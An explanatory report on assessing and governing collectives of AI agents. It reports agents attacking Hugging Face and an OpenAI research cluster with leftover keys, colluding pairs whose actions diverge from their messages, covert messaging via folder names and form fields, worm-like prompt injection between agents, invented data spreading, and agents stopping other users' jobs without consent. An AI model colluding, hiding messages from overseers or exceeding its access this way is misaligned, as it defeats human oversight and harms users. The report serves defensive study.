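Coordination is also hard to test for in field data. Murtuza paired edits that the wiki agents made to the same page within 24 hours, counted the pairs by different agents, and shuffled the agents' names 2,000 times to estimate the count expected by chance. The first test found strong evidence of coordination (p ≈ 0.0005), but only because the pool of pairs mistakenly excluded those by a single agent, so no shuffle could exceed the real count. In the corrected test, different agents made 24,052 of 27,162 pairs (88.55%), significantly fewer than expected by chance. Agents mostly made several edits in a row to pages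 they were already working on.

Yet the wiki was full of relay messages, so this test missed coordination that anyone could read on the page. One likely reason is that an agent that reads an answer there and uses it elsewhere leaves no edit. Murtuza also warns that 606 agents give the test limited power to detect moderate coordination. Looser measures overcount. Counting every edit that followed another agent's edit to the same page within a day would label 61.9% of all edits as coordination. Adding eight heavily used pages, including the front page, raised the number of pairs from 27,162 to 556,513, because nearly every visitor edits such pages.

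Nakamura and colleagues compared agents' messages with their actions. In simulated cooperative work, such as scheduling meetings or moving patients between hospitals, they gave two agents a private channel without telling them to favour themselves. They tested 19 models, comparing each with a control run that had only the public channel. They assessed actions by measuring regret, the reward an agent missed by not making its best choice while everyone else's choices stayed the same. The pair had an advantage if its average regret was lower than that of the other agents. An AI judge scored the conversations for collusion from 0 to 5.

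The private channel increased the pair's advantage in 11 of the 19 models (57.89%), but raised the judge's score by a point or more in only 2 (10.53%). When the instructions told the pair to maximise their own joint reward, both figures were 15 of 19. The 11 is weak evidence of an effect, because random variation alone would have put about half the models above zero. The channel also gave the pair more room to communicate, and Nakamura and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot fully separate this from the effect of secrecy. The mismatch between the pairs' messages and their actions is more useful to an auditor. Some pairs gained an advantage with little sign of it in their messages, while others planned to collude and then often made cooperative choices.

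All three methods start from a list of agents or names. In July 2026 nobody had such a list.

### How two other fields prove coordination

US securities law has dealt with a similar problem since 1968. An investor who acquires more than 5% of a class of a public company's shares has to disclose it, and several investors could avoid disclosure by each staying just below that threshold. The law therefore treats people who "act as a group" to acquire, hold or dispose of shares as a single person and adds up their holdings. Similarly, AI agents can each stay within their own permissions while together doing something none of them is permitted to do alone.

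The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) said in guidance printed in the Federal Register (2023) that proving a group doesn't require an express agreement among its members, but does require at least some sign of an informal arrangement or of coordination towards a common purpose. Similar actions are not conclusive, and accidental contact is not enough. Courts have relied on circumstantial evidence such as a common plan, strategy meetings, a pattern of coordinated purchases, attempts to recruit others, and communication among the members. The law firm Cleary Gottlieb (2026) notes that some courts accept an unwritten "understanding". An older law-journal note, *Group Formation Under Section 13(d)*, proposes that courts presume an agreement once a plaintiff shows communication, a common objective and acts in furtherance of it. This proposal combines three of the four tests and leaves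 out common control, which makes sense because the law is aimed at investors who don't share an owner.

In the SEC's examples, whether shareholders form a group depends on what they do with what they hear. Shareholders who only discuss a company do not form one. But if a large investor privately reveals that it is about to file a disclosure, in order to get others to buy, and they buy as a direct result, the investor and the buyers may all be a group. The same test would distinguish an agent that only reads a stolen password on a message board from one that uses it.

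Some investors find the standard too vague. The Committee on Capital Markets Regulation's *Request for Revised Guidance for Determining “Group” Status of Investors* (2026) asks the SEC to recognise a group only where shareholders have agreed to act together. It gives the example of a mutual fund and an activist fund that discuss a company, reach favourable views separately and both buy shares. The Committee says that uncertainty over such cases leads fund managers to talk less. Operators of AI agents could create a milder version of this problem by stopping agents from sharing warnings about malicious websites, for fear of creating a collective. But a rule that required agreement would have missed much of the July 2026 group, because most of its members seem to have joined without agreeing to act together. Investigators of AI agents also have evidence that the SEC lacks, because agents often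 write down their reasons for acting, although that text is not always reliable.

Social media companies usually don't know at first who owns the accounts. In 2018 Facebook began removing networks for "coordinated inauthentic behavior", meaning accounts or pages that work together to mislead people about who they are or what they are doing. The rule is about conduct, so the company can remove a whole network even if each post would be acceptable alone. Its investigators can use login records, links between accounts, timing and copied material. Outside researchers can't see the login records, so they often look for accounts that repeatedly share the same link within seconds of one another, though this method can also flag enthusiastic fans.

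Platforms therefore give more weight to patterns of behaviour than the SEC does, but their rule also requires deception. It would cover the fifty fake reviewers but fits the July agents poorly, since most of them posted to one another under recognisable names and did not try to pass as unrelated people. A standard for agents needs something closer to the policy on "coordinated social harm" that Facebook added in 2021, which covers networks of mostly genuine accounts that organise to break its other rules.

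The amount of proof needed to treat agents as one collective should depend on the consequences of doing so. The owner of a website under attack may see only a pattern of requests, which is enough to justify blocking them for an hour. Holding several companies responsible for a joint act should require more, including evidence that the agents had a communication channel and acted on what came through it. An operator with full logs can often provide that evidence, but the victim usually can't.

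### Members that join, multiply and leave

The size of a collective depends on the rule for counting its members. In July 2026, many agents used the main message board without taking part in the attack on Hugging Face. Murtuza counted 3,102 agents on the wiki, and 606 after excluding agents with fewer than five edits and all activity on the busiest pages. An early version of the analysis dropped the less active agents at the start, which removed some pages because only those agents had edited them. Many of the names may also not correspond to separate instances, since an agent can post under more than one.

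Under securities law, according to a note in the Federal Register, an investor who receives a tip joins the group only when it buys shares in response, even if it already owned some. Once the group exists, any member's later purchases count as the group's, but transfers between members don't count as new acquisitions. A new member can also change everyone's duties. In an example from the SEC (2025), a group that had been filing the shorter of two disclosure forms had to switch to the longer one after adding a member with more than 2% of the shares.

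An agent joins a collective when it first takes an action that depends on another member and contributes to the joint result. Reading a message is not enough. Any access the agent then gains counts towards what the collective can reach, but passing a password from one member to another leaves the total unchanged. A new member with administrator rights may suddenly make the collective more dangerous, which is a reason to assess the collective again.

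Unlike an investor, a member agent can start new instances, and Reid and colleagues point out that somebody has to govern these for as long as they run. An instance that a member starts for the group's purposes belongs to the group from its first step, because its instructions came from inside the group. When an instance ends, it stops being a current member but stays on record as a member for the period in which it acted, so that a group can't clear its history by letting its members finish.

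The hardest decision is whether a successor belongs to the same collective. An agent may leave notes, keys or code that another picks up days later, when no original member is still running. If the newcomer uses them to continue the same conduct, it has joined the same collective. By this rule, the agents that used leftover keys to enter an OpenAI research cluster on 19 July 2026 belonged to the earlier group, even those from a separate test. The board that OpenAI wiped on 5 July and the one that agents began on 8 July are better treated as two collectives, since there is no sign that the old notes survived.

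This rule applies only to agents linked to particular conduct, so an agent that finds an old script a year later and uses it to rename some files has not joined an attack. Applying the rule requires knowing when each agent joined. Credentials that record membership could supply those dates for groups that someone designed. For other groups, an investigator has to work out when each agent first acted on what another had left, which is hard because many shared services record who wrote a file but not who read it.

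## Why individually secure agents can form an insecure collective

The argument for assessing groups of agents is that standards mostly certify components, such as a single agent or one firm's system, and that some security properties can disappear when components that each have them interact. If both claims are true, agents that have each passed an assessment can together pose a risk that nobody has assessed.

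One sound example is enough to show that individually secure agents *can* form an insecure collective, and computer scientists have had such examples since the 1980s. Measuring how often this happens with AI agents, and how much harm it does, requires experiments, most of which date from 2026.

In *NIST RFI Response*, Mallah (2026) argues on behalf of the Future of Life Institute, which works on large-scale risks from AI, that NIST's main frameworks, including the SP 800-53 catalogue, are a good basis for access control and logging but do not address emergent behaviour in groups, tacit collusion or failures that affect many agents at once. This fairly describes usual practice, but standards could cover groups, since ISO/IEC's definition includes combinations. A firm that submits its whole customer-service pipeline for assessment has submitted a small group. Mallah's point is strongest for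 groups that nobody would submit, such as agents from several firms or agents that nobody meant to connect.

### A secret that leaks when two machines are connected

In 1982 Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer proposed a strict definition of secrecy called *noninterference*. It divides users into high users, who work with secrets, and low users, who must not learn them. A system satisfies noninterference if nothing the high users do affects what the low users see.

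*Formal approaches to information hiding* (2011) explains that different teams usually build different parts of a large system, so it would be very convenient to verify each part separately and conclude that the whole is secure. McCullough's *Specifications for Multi-Level Security and a Hook-Up Property* (1987) showed that when systems behave partly at random, each part can satisfy noninterference even though the whole does not.

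In an example modeled on McCullough's, machine A receives secret messages from high users and, at the end of the day, publishes whether the number of secret messages it handled was odd or even. A also sends out a random number of secret dummy messages and includes them in the count, so a low user can't learn anything from the published result about how many real messages arrived. Machine B works the same way, so each machine is secure on its own.

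Now an engineer connects them so that each sends its dummies to the other. Suppose three real messages reach A from outside, A sends four dummies to B, and B sends two to A. A has handled nine messages and publishes "odd". B has handled six and publishes "even". Both counts include the same six dummies, so only the real messages can make the two words differ. Anyone who compares the words learns that an odd number of real messages arrived, which the dummies would have hidden if only one agent had published its count.

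An auditor would have trouble finding this leak in the logs. Many security rules apply to one *trace*, the record of one run of a system. If the rule is that no payment leaves without approval, a single unapproved payment in one log proves a breach. But a log in which A publishes "odd" does not show whether A leaked anything. That depends on whether A could equally well have published "odd" if the high users had done something else, and so on all the runs the system could have had. *A General Theory of Composition for Trace Sets* (McLean, 1994) therefore treated secrecy of this kind as a property of sets of traces. In 2008 Michael Clarkson and Fred Schneider named such properties *hyperproperties*.

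McLean's proof uses a system in which every secret input can occur with every public output. It is secure because the output reveals nothing about the input. Removing every run except those in which the public output repeats the secret input produces a system that leaks the whole secret, even though the secure system allowed each of the remaining runs. Connecting two systems can remove runs in the same way. Before the connection, A and B could publish any combination of "odd" and "even", but afterwards the number of real messages determines whether the two words match.

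Whether secrecy survives depends on how the parts are connected. McLean found that it generally survives when one system passes its output to the next, but often fails when the second system also sends something back. Zakinthinos and Lee (1995) proved that noninterference survives composition without feedback, and gave a method for preserving it when there is feedback. Mantel (2002) showed that joining systems can even help, because some security properties emerge only when the parts are combined. Secrecy should therefore be easier to preserve in a pipeline of agents that passes work in one direction than among agents that converse with each other.

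### Three harmless facts that identify a patient

A group can also break a privacy rule without randomness or clever mathematics. Suppose a hospital has three agents that fill in a research file about a patient whose identity must stay secret. Each agent may add one attribute that does not identify her on its own. The scheduling agent sees that the file has no location and adds her ZIP code. The billing agent adds her date of birth, and the records agent adds her sex. Together, these three attributes can identify her.

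Suppose 10,000 people live in that ZIP code. Roughly 11,000 Americans share her date of birth, and half the country shares her sex, so no single attribute identifies her. But only about 5,000 of the ZIP code's residents are women, and if people live to about 80, those women are spread over some 29,000 possible birth dates. On average, only 0.17 other women there would share her date of birth, so there is about an 84% chance that the three attributes combined match only her. In a ZIP code with 30,000 residents, the chance falls to about 60%.

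In 2000 the computer scientist Latanya Sweeney estimated from 1990 census data that these three attributes single out 87% of the US population. In 2006 Philippe Golle put the figure at 63%, using data from the 2000 census. By either estimate, the file would expose most people. Putting a name to a patient also requires a list that has the same attributes alongside names. Sweeney used a voter roll to find the medical records of the governor of Massachusetts in supposedly anonymous hospital data.

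The three agents are a collective because each one added what the others had left blank. An assessor who checked each agent's log separately would find one permitted disclosure in each and pass all three agents. To find the breach, the assessor would have to look at the file or read the three logs together, which is easy inside one hospital. Reid and colleagues point out that when the agents belong to several organisations, small leaks can add up in ways that no single organisation can see.

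A single agent can produce a similar problem over time. *Securing Agentic AI* (Lotfi and Karim, 2026) describes an agent that allocates capacity on a mobile network and gives the emergency services slightly less of it at each step. Every step passes its check, but the network eventually misses a required recovery time. With one agent, though, the operator has the whole sequence in one place.

### Reviewers that miss the same faults

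A *common-mode failure* strikes several components together because they share a cause. It is a particular danger when one AI model checks another's work. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the formula for how often two reviewers will both miss a fault. If *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the shares of faults that each one misses, and *ρ* is the correlation between their misses, then

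share both miss = *p*₁*p*₂ + *ρ* × √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)) × √(*p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

If two reviewers each miss 10% of faults and their misses are independent (*ρ* = 0), both miss the same fault 0.1 × 0.1, or 1%, of the time. If their misses correlate at 0.8, this rises to 0.01 + 0.8 × 0.3 × 0.3, or 8.2%. Testing each reviewer alone would give the same results in both cases, because each still misses 10% of faults.

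A correlation of 0.8 is high for two different models but realistic for two copies of one. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), small models estimated quantities, and the errors of two runs of the same model correlated at 0.73 to 0.91 across four data sets, compared with 0.37 to 0.60 for different models. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge how pairs of sentences relate, and found an average correlation of 0.39. Human forecasters share errors too, but *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) gives a typical range of only 0.1 to 0.3 for them, compared with an average of 0.77 for three older AI models on the same kind of task. These figures come from different tasks and kinds of error, so they are only a rough guide to how correlated reviewers' errors would be.

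| Correlation | Both reviewers miss | Second misses what the first missed | Errors that correlate about this strongly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 10% | Independent reviewers, in theory |
| 0.2 | 2.8% | 28% | Human forecasters |
| 0.39 | 4.5% | 45% | The nine models tested by Kohli |
| 0.8 | 8.2% | 82% | Two runs of one small model |

Adding reviewers helps little when they tend to make the same errors. Kohli calculated that a panel of nine models was equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes. The panel was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for its best member, and when all nine models agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time. By the same formula, any number of reviewers whose errors correlate at 0.8 is equivalent to at most 1.25 independent reviewers.

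Using a reviewer from another developer is the obvious remedy, but it brought little or no benefit in a test by Gorbett and colleagues. They studied 15 models from five families, using simple classifiers to read each model's verdict from its internal activity. With one type of classifier, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, that share rose slightly. The formula explains why the gain is small. For two reviewers who each miss 10%, the same drop in correlation reduces joint misses from 4.2% to 3.3%. Halving each reviewer's miss rate, with the correlation still at 0.36, would reduce them to 2.0%.

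Shared errors are also hard to detect, because agreement looks the same whether the reviewers are right or wrong. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) shows that, without further assumptions, nobody can identify an error common to all judges from their scores alone. Gorbett and colleagues offer a partial solution, which is to check whether models accept contradictory statements. If two models both accept "61 is larger than 72" and "61 is smaller than 72", they must share an error, and we can tell this without knowing which statement is true. But if both accept the false statement and reject the true one, this check can't distinguish them from two models that are right.

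Using the same model for several agents weakens *separation of duties*, the control under which nobody can both start and approve an important action. A firm could have one instance prepare payments and another instance of the same model approve them. The instances have separate credentials and records, so the firm formally complies. This does protect against some attacks. If a malicious web page hijacks the first instance, that instance still can't approve its own payment, and the second hasn't read the page. But if the malicious text is in the invoice, both instances will read it, and text that fools one will probably fool the other.

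The protection is weaker against honest mistakes. If the two instances' errors have a correlation of 0.8, the approving instance catches only 18 of every 100 faults that the first one missed, whereas an independent reviewer with the same skill would catch 90. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026), a paper on AI code review, argues that using a different model is not enough, because the reviewer also needs an outside statement of what the work is supposed to do. For a payment, that statement might be the purchase order and the delivery record.

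Copies can also fail together when all of them have correct information. Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), in *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity*, had agents submit jobs to two simulated servers before a deadline. In one test, nine agents each had a job left, and one server could take six jobs and the other two. The agents saw a true record showing that the larger server had recovered from a failure. In all 24 groups of Claude Haiku 5.5 agents given this record and a note on how recovery worked, all nine agents chose the larger server, so three jobs failed while the smaller server was idle. With two other models, the requests spread out when each agent was given a different number without being told what it was for. The nine agents were not coordinating, so they were not a collective, but an assessor who tested only one of them would not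 have found the problem.

### Errors and instructions that spread

When agents pass work to one another, they can accept another agent's mistake as fact. Reid and colleagues describe a case from the AI Village, a public experiment in which agents share a chat and a file system. In mid-2025 an agent running on OpenAI's o3 invented a contact list of 93 people. Another agent, asked to find the list, created an empty file with a suitable name, and later agents took the file as proof that the list existed. Four agents spent four days looking for it, although people repeatedly told them that it wasn't real. The agents ran on models from different companies, but this did not prevent the error from spreading.

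Lotfi and Karim cite research showing that a malicious instruction hidden in one agent's input can make that agent pass it on to others, much as a computer worm spreads, even when the agents do not share all their messages. Once the instruction gets past the first agent's defences, it reaches the others as a request from another agent, and Reid and colleagues warn that models tend to treat such requests as authorised. If all the agents run on the same model, the attacker needs only one text that works on it.

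### Teams compared with single agents

The experiments that come closest to testing the argument give the same job to one agent and to a group. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared a single agent with a team of nine, in which a manager divided a programming job among eight coders. All nine ran on the same model. The paper tested five Claude models, typically with about 30 runs of each arrangement.

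In one task, the agents built a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The instructions required the program to catch at least 95% of cases and cost no more than $1,000 per patient on average. No program could do both, since catching 95% of cases among the test patients would cost at least $1,445 per patient. The teams' programs put much more weight on saving money than the single agents' programs did. With Mythos Preview, the most capable model, the share of cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for teams than for single agents. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.6, but only 5 for Opus 4.1 and 1 for Sonnet 4.6.

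The order changed in a second task, building a news recommender that limited misinformation. Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, and the other models had gaps of 12 to 17. So a developer can't predict how a team will do from how safely one agent behaves, or even from how that agent's teams behave on another task.

Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the gap to *diffusion of responsibility*. Each coder finished its own part, and often nobody checked whether the whole program was safe. An AI model read the transcripts to see whether any agent had tested the finished program, noticed the harm and tried to fix it. In the sepsis task, adjusting for these three behaviours reduced single agents' average advantage over teams from 24 points to 4. This is good evidence for the explanation but not proof, because the researchers observed the behaviours rather than assigning them.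 In the recommender task, the behaviours consistently accounted for part of the gap only with Opus 4.7.

Neither a group chat nor a reviewer for every coder reliably closed the gap, even when the reviewers were told to look for safety problems. The best remedy was to have the manager write a safety specification and put one coder in charge of the whole program's safety, with authority to change any file. In the sepsis task, the share of cases caught was 32 percentage points higher with this remedy than with the plain team. The coder in charge ran on the same model as the others, yet it helped more than eight copies reviewing the parts. This suggests that in these tasks the reviewers' narrow scope was a bigger problem than their shared errors.

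Both programming tasks came from earlier work that had already found a gap, so they provide little evidence of how common such gaps are. In another test with ten consulting assignments, the gap was clear for Opus 4.1 and smaller for most of the other models.

*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) studied teams of agents that each worked for a different person, in 77 scenarios where the people had to share something scarce. It compared these teams with a single coordinator that received everyone's requests. When the people were researchers sharing a computing budget, the coordinator running on Opus 5 achieved 64% of the best possible value, compared with 30% for a team of agents that could message one another and 7% for a team that could not. Larger teams were more passive. As teams grew from four agents to sixteen, the share of agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol that did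 anything fell from 82% to 25%.

Agents running on the GPT models and Qwen also harmed each other's users by stopping or shrinking their jobs without consent, about four to seven times per run. Agents running on Opus 5 never did this. Runs with such interference usually had higher total scores than other runs of the same scenario, so an assessor who measured only the group's output would have rewarded the interference.

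A lack of communication did not always explain the teams' failures. In a simulated clinic, where each caller's agent had to find an urgent appointment, teams that could not send messages usually did at least as well as teams that could. Paliskara and colleagues examined scenarios where a patient's details arrived over several calls. For 80% of the patients whom Opus 5 teams failed to book in time, at least one agent had all the necessary facts by the end. Stricter booking instructions raised the teams' overall success rate from 70.5% to 95.3%, above the coordinator's 84.3%.

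A team can outperform a single agent when its instructions suit the task. These experiments measured performance, not resistance to attack, and used scenarios built around scarcity. A coordinator is also not always an option, since people with competing interests may not want to share an agent.

### Monitoring one agent at a time

Mallah argues that monitoring each agent separately cannot detect emergent conduct "by structural design, not merely by degree of coverage". The main example is Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, where members created a "religion", hired people outside normal channels and wrote malware, although no designer had intended any of it. On this view, a scheme that certifies individual agents would certify such a group as secure.

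The claim is right about the patient's file, where no agent's log contains anything wrong, and about reviewers with shared blind spots, because one reviewer's record cannot show a correlation. But it does not hold in every case. An ordinary monitor watching a single agent could catch it writing malware, and in July 2026 many of the agents that attacked Hugging Face wrote in their reasoning that they were out of bounds. A monitor on one of them could have raised an alarm, though it would not have shown how many others were involved or how they communicated. Mallah wants monitoring of the whole population as well as of each agent, but says that methods for detecting emergent coordination are at an early stage and that nobody has validated one.

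### How far constrained interfaces can help

McCullough and other computer scientists kept working on composition after the results of the 1980s. McCullough (1990), in *A hookup theorem for multilevel security*, described a stricter property called restrictiveness and showed that systems with this property form a secure whole when connected. Shi, McDermid and Moffett (1993), in *Applying noninterference to composition of systems*, objected that such properties can demand more of each part than necessary. They proposed accounting for how the parts connect by stating what each part relies on and what it guarantees in return.

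This is the idea behind *assume-guarantee reasoning*. Each component has a guarantee that holds as long as its surroundings meet certain assumptions, and whoever connects the components checks that every assumption is met. In the example of the two machines, A guarantees secrecy on the assumption that nobody else publishes a count of its dummy messages. B publishes that count, so the check fails before anyone connects them. Cryptographers have a related approach called *universal composability*, which Ran Canetti introduced in 2001. A protocol meets this standard if no outsider, even one running other protocols alongside it, can distinguish it from an ideal version in which a fully trusted party performs the task. Protocols that meet the standard stay secure when combined, but for some tasks no protocol can meet it without an additional trusted element, such as a shared random string.

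Individually secure parts can form a secure whole if "secure" includes the right assumptions about the other parts. This partly applies to AI agents. Reid and colleagues recommend that agents pass work to one another as forms with fixed fields instead of paragraphs. They also describe systems in which agents handle only placeholders for private data, and an ordinary program inserts the real values after checking who may receive them. The program does not interpret language, so persuasive wording cannot get around its checks. Paliskara and colleagues tested a simple rule of this kind with agents placing group orders. Team members had nearly always sent the relevant request, but the agent placing the order had often not yet received it. When the software blocked checkout until that agent had read its messages, Opus 5 agents honoured the request on a second attempt in 73% of the previously failed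 orders, compared with 46% without the rule.

Free text undermines the method at several points. The person connecting two agents has to state what each may assume about the other's messages, but a paragraph can contain data, a false claim of authority or a hidden instruction. One would want to assume that a message will not change what the recipient is trying to do, but no program can reliably check this. Nor can anyone yet prove a guarantee about what a language model will write. Developers can only measure how often it misbehaves, and Reid and colleagues cite tests in which models leaked private information in roughly 40% of meeting summaries despite explicit instructions not to. A conversation is also a feedback loop, and secrecy fails most often in feedback loops.

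Even for well-behaved components, the theory covers less than a firm would need. *Using Architecture to Reason about Information Security* (2014) notes that research on composition has mostly studied one simple policy, which lets information flow only from low users to high users. A hospital's agents also have to release some private information to certain parties, such as a bill to an insurer.

Agents can still leak information when they exchange forms instead of free text. A ZIP code, a date of birth and a sex can together identify a patient, but each fits a fixed field, so the patient's file would pass any format check, and only a rule about the combination would stop it. Forms can also carry hidden messages. A field with eight options conveys up to three bits, so a thousand forms, each with one such field, could carry about 375 characters, more than enough for a password. Guarantees about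 individual reviewers also don't ensure that a pair will do better. If each misses at most 10% of faults and nobody knows how their errors correlate, the strongest guarantee is that at most 10% of faults will get past both.

The biggest weakness is that every guarantee covers only the interfaces someone has listed. In July 2026, agents passed messages through the names of folders in a software repository, which no designer would have listed as an interface between them. An operator can still protect the actions that matter most. For example, if a payment program accepts only a form signed with the approver's key, agents may discuss the payment however they like. The guarantee covers the payment but not the discussion, and it holds only while the agents have no other way to get to the key or the money.

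## Identity, permissions and the accountable owner of a collective

A payment program that accepts only forms signed with the approver's key can establish which key signed a form. The key identifies a single agent only if no other agent holds it, and in many firms several do. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026), a review of identity standards, cites figures showing that only 21.9% of organisations treat agents as having their own identities. Another 45.6% run them on shared API keys, which are strings of characters that a program sends to a service to gain access.

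If forty agents share a key and one starts deleting customer files, the log can't show which agent did it, just as with a shared service account. Revoking the key would also stop all forty. The software vendor DataRobot's guide, *What a first-class agent identity actually is*, therefore says an agent's identity is safe only if it can be revoked separately.

The shared key has one accidental advantage, which is that if the service limits it to 1,000 requests an hour, the limit covers all forty agents together. Forty separate keys would let the firm tell the agents apart, but each key would have its own limit, and nothing in the keys would show that the agents were working together. A collective therefore needs one record that identifies each agent and another that shows which agents belong to it.

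### How an agent gets an identity

Otsuka and colleagues distinguish four things that an agent's "identity" can mean, none of which describes a group. The model's identity is its file of weights. The agent's identity is its configuration, such as its standing instructions and the tools it may use. The workload's identity is one running process on one machine, and the delegated identity is the authority that a person or organisation has handed over. Instances of one agent share a model and a configuration, so they usually differ only in their workload identity.

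The usual way to hand over authority is OAuth 2.0, the protocol behind the buttons that let one website use an account on another. A user logs in and consents, and an authorisation server issues a token, a piece of data that sets out what its holder may do and for how long. The agent sends the token with each request. Most tokens are *bearer* tokens, which work for whoever holds them. NIST warned in August 2026 that such a token does not prove who is presenting it, and that tokens are often left unprotected in configuration files and logs. In September, NIST (2026) finalised guidelines on protecting tokens from misuse.

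A stricter design, called proof of possession, ties the token to a private key. The agent must use that key to sign each request, including its time and destination, so a thief who copies only the token can't use it.

SPIFFE (Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone) gives identities to running programs instead of users. Its reference software, SPIRE, runs a helper program on each machine. When a process requests an identity, the helper checks facts that the process can't easily fake, such as the software image it runs from and the cloud machine it runs on. If these match an entry in a register, SPIRE issues a short-lived certificate. Two programs with these certificates can verify each other without sharing a password. Otsuka and colleagues rate this as the most mature way to authenticate agents, and the payments company Block uses it in production alongside OAuth.

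SPIFFE can give each copy its own key, but a firm may still register all the copies under one name. Its logs then have to record each copy's certificate as well as the name, or four thousand copies will again look like one. The certificate also identifies only the process. A prompt injection can change what an agent is trying to do without changing anything that SPIRE checks. Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Who is the 'I' in AI?* that SPIFFE also doesn't establish which model is running.

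### Where the standards stop

NIST has been working on agent identity since it released a concept paper in February 2026. *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026) reports that the paper drew over 600 formal responses. In October, NIST published *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth et al., 2026), the second post in a series. The first post, in August, argued for building on existing standards and promised a follow-up on the principles needed for durable designs. The series recommends that every agent have its own identifier, credentials and permissions, bound to the user or system that operates it. Tokens should be short-lived, narrow in scope and valid only for the service that needs them.

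That would solve the problem of the forty agents with one key, but the firm would still have no identifier for the group. NIST is more cautious about agents that consumers run, because a company has little or no control over their identities and may be unable to tell an agent from the person who lent it a password. Doug Cossa, a US intelligence official, said in August that federal agencies had no unified system for establishing an agent's identity, as PYMNTS reported in *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents* (2026).

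Otsuka and colleagues review ten standards and guidance documents and find that none covers the whole life of an agent's identity. The only entry they rate as ready for use is SPIFFE with the related standard WIMSE, which covers identity but not permissions. They rate OAuth "partial" because it handles a single handover of authority well but a chain of them badly. SAML, an older standard for logging in through a browser, fails because an agent has no browser session.

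Two protocols written for agents also get a "partial" rating. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) connects agents to tools, and an agent that has logged in to an MCP server can typically use every tool on it. Agent2Agent (A2A) lets agents find one another through "agent cards" that list their skills and operators. The operator writes the card, and a signature on it proves only who published it.

*Access Control for Agentic AI* (Wei and Xiong, 2026) cites a measurement of 7,973 MCP servers reachable over the internet, 40.55% of which offered their tools without authentication. Of the servers that used OAuth, 119 were tested, and all had at least one authentication flaw.

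Otsuka and colleagues name five gaps that no current technology or regulation closes:

- semantic intent verification
- recursive delegation accountability
- agent identity integrity
- governance opacity and enforcement
- operational sustainability

Intent and delegation matter most for a collective. A service can verify an agent's certificate but cannot check whether the agent's next action fits the task someone gave it. When work passes through several agents, no production-ready standard lets every service along the way trace the authority back to a person. The review calls these gaps structural and says more engineering alone will not close them. That seems right about intent but is probably too pessimistic about delegation, where much of what is missing is an agreed format.

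### Three ways to identify a group

The simplest approach is to bind every agent to a named owner and treat agents with the same owner as related. SpruceID, a company that sells identity software, recommended to NIST that each agent's chain of delegation lead back to a responsible legal person. An agent's credential would then contain identifiers for the instance and its owner, and a service that trusts the issuer could check both. This would prove that someone with the owner's key authorised the agent, but it wouldn't show which of the owner's agents work together. It also wouldn't identify a group whose agents have different owners, and such a group may have no one accountable for it as a whole, even if every owner is conscientious.

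A group of agents can have its own identifier with a dated membership list. Each entry records an agent instance, its owner, and when it joined and left. If an agent exports a file at 14:07 and the list shows it left at 14:05, an auditor can ask why it still had access. Members' credentials can carry the group identifier, so a service can apply one limit to the whole group.

The list's reliability depends on the person or program that keeps it. A registrar could backdate an entry to move an agent out of the group before an incident, so the list should be a log that accepts new entries but lets nobody alter old ones. Software would have to write the entries for a system that starts four thousand instances a day. The list also contains only declared members, so the July 2026 agents would not have appeared on one, because nobody had declared a group.

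In a *group signature*, a cryptographic scheme that David Chaum and Eugène van Heyst introduced in 1991, any member can sign for the group. An outsider can verify that a member signed, but only a designated manager can identify which one. This suits a company that wants to prove a message came from its agents without revealing how it organises them.

A *threshold signature* proves that several members took part. The group has one public key, and each of *n* members holds a share of the matching private key. Any *t* of them can produce a signature together, but fewer cannot. Many schemes rely on the fact that it takes *t* points to determine a curve of a certain type. With *t* = 3, the curve is a parabola, the private key is the height at which it crosses the vertical axis, and each share is another point on it. Three shares determine the parabola, but two don't narrow down the key, because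 a parabola through two given points can cross the axis at any height. The members never need to reassemble the key, because each computes a partial signature from its own share.

Suppose three of five agents must sign a payment, and each has a 10% chance of approving a fraudulent one. If their errors are independent, the chance that at least three approve it is

10 × 0.1³ × 0.9² + 5 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9 + 0.1⁵ ≈ 0.86%

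If all five agents run on one model and are always fooled by the same texts, the chance is 10%, the same as with one agent. The signature is equally valid in both cases.

All of these methods are vulnerable to a *Sybil attack*, in which one party poses as many. In 2002, John Douceur showed that such attacks are practically always possible without a trusted authority to vouch for identities. Agents make them cheap, and Ramil and colleagues assume an attacker who can copy models and register valid identities at negligible cost. Every member of the attacker's "Sybil swarm" would pass an identity check.

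| Method | What it proves | To whom | How one party can pose as many |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named owner for each agent | That the owner's key authorised the agent | Any service that trusts the issuer | By registering agents under shell companies or borrowed names |
| Group identifier and dated list | That an agent was a declared member at a given time | Auditors, and services with access to the list | By filling the list with its own instances |
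| Group signature | That some member signed | Anyone with the group's public key | By signing repeatedly, since outsiders can't count the signers |
| Threshold signature | That at least *t* shares took part | Anyone with the group's public key | By holding *t* shares |

Ramil and colleagues propose binding each agent to a human principal and tying its identity to a fingerprint of its model and a record of its behaviour. The fingerprint helps detect a swapped model, but every copy of a model has the same fingerprint, so it can't distinguish fifty agents from one agent copied fifty times. The human principals can be used to make that distinction if somebody has checked that they are fifty different people. This requires verifying the identities of people and companies, which banks already do, though imperfectly.

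Privacy protections make it harder to count how many agents belong to one owner. Otsuka and colleagues describe credentials based on zero-knowledge proofs, which let an agent prove that it holds a valid credential without revealing anything else. One advertised benefit is that services can't link an agent's visits to each other. This would also prevent a ticket seller from noticing that fifty buyers were agents with the same owner.

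A firm would probably want a named owner for every agent, a membership list for each group it builds, and threshold signatures for a few irreversible actions. None of these would reveal a group that has a reason to hide or that nobody set out to create.
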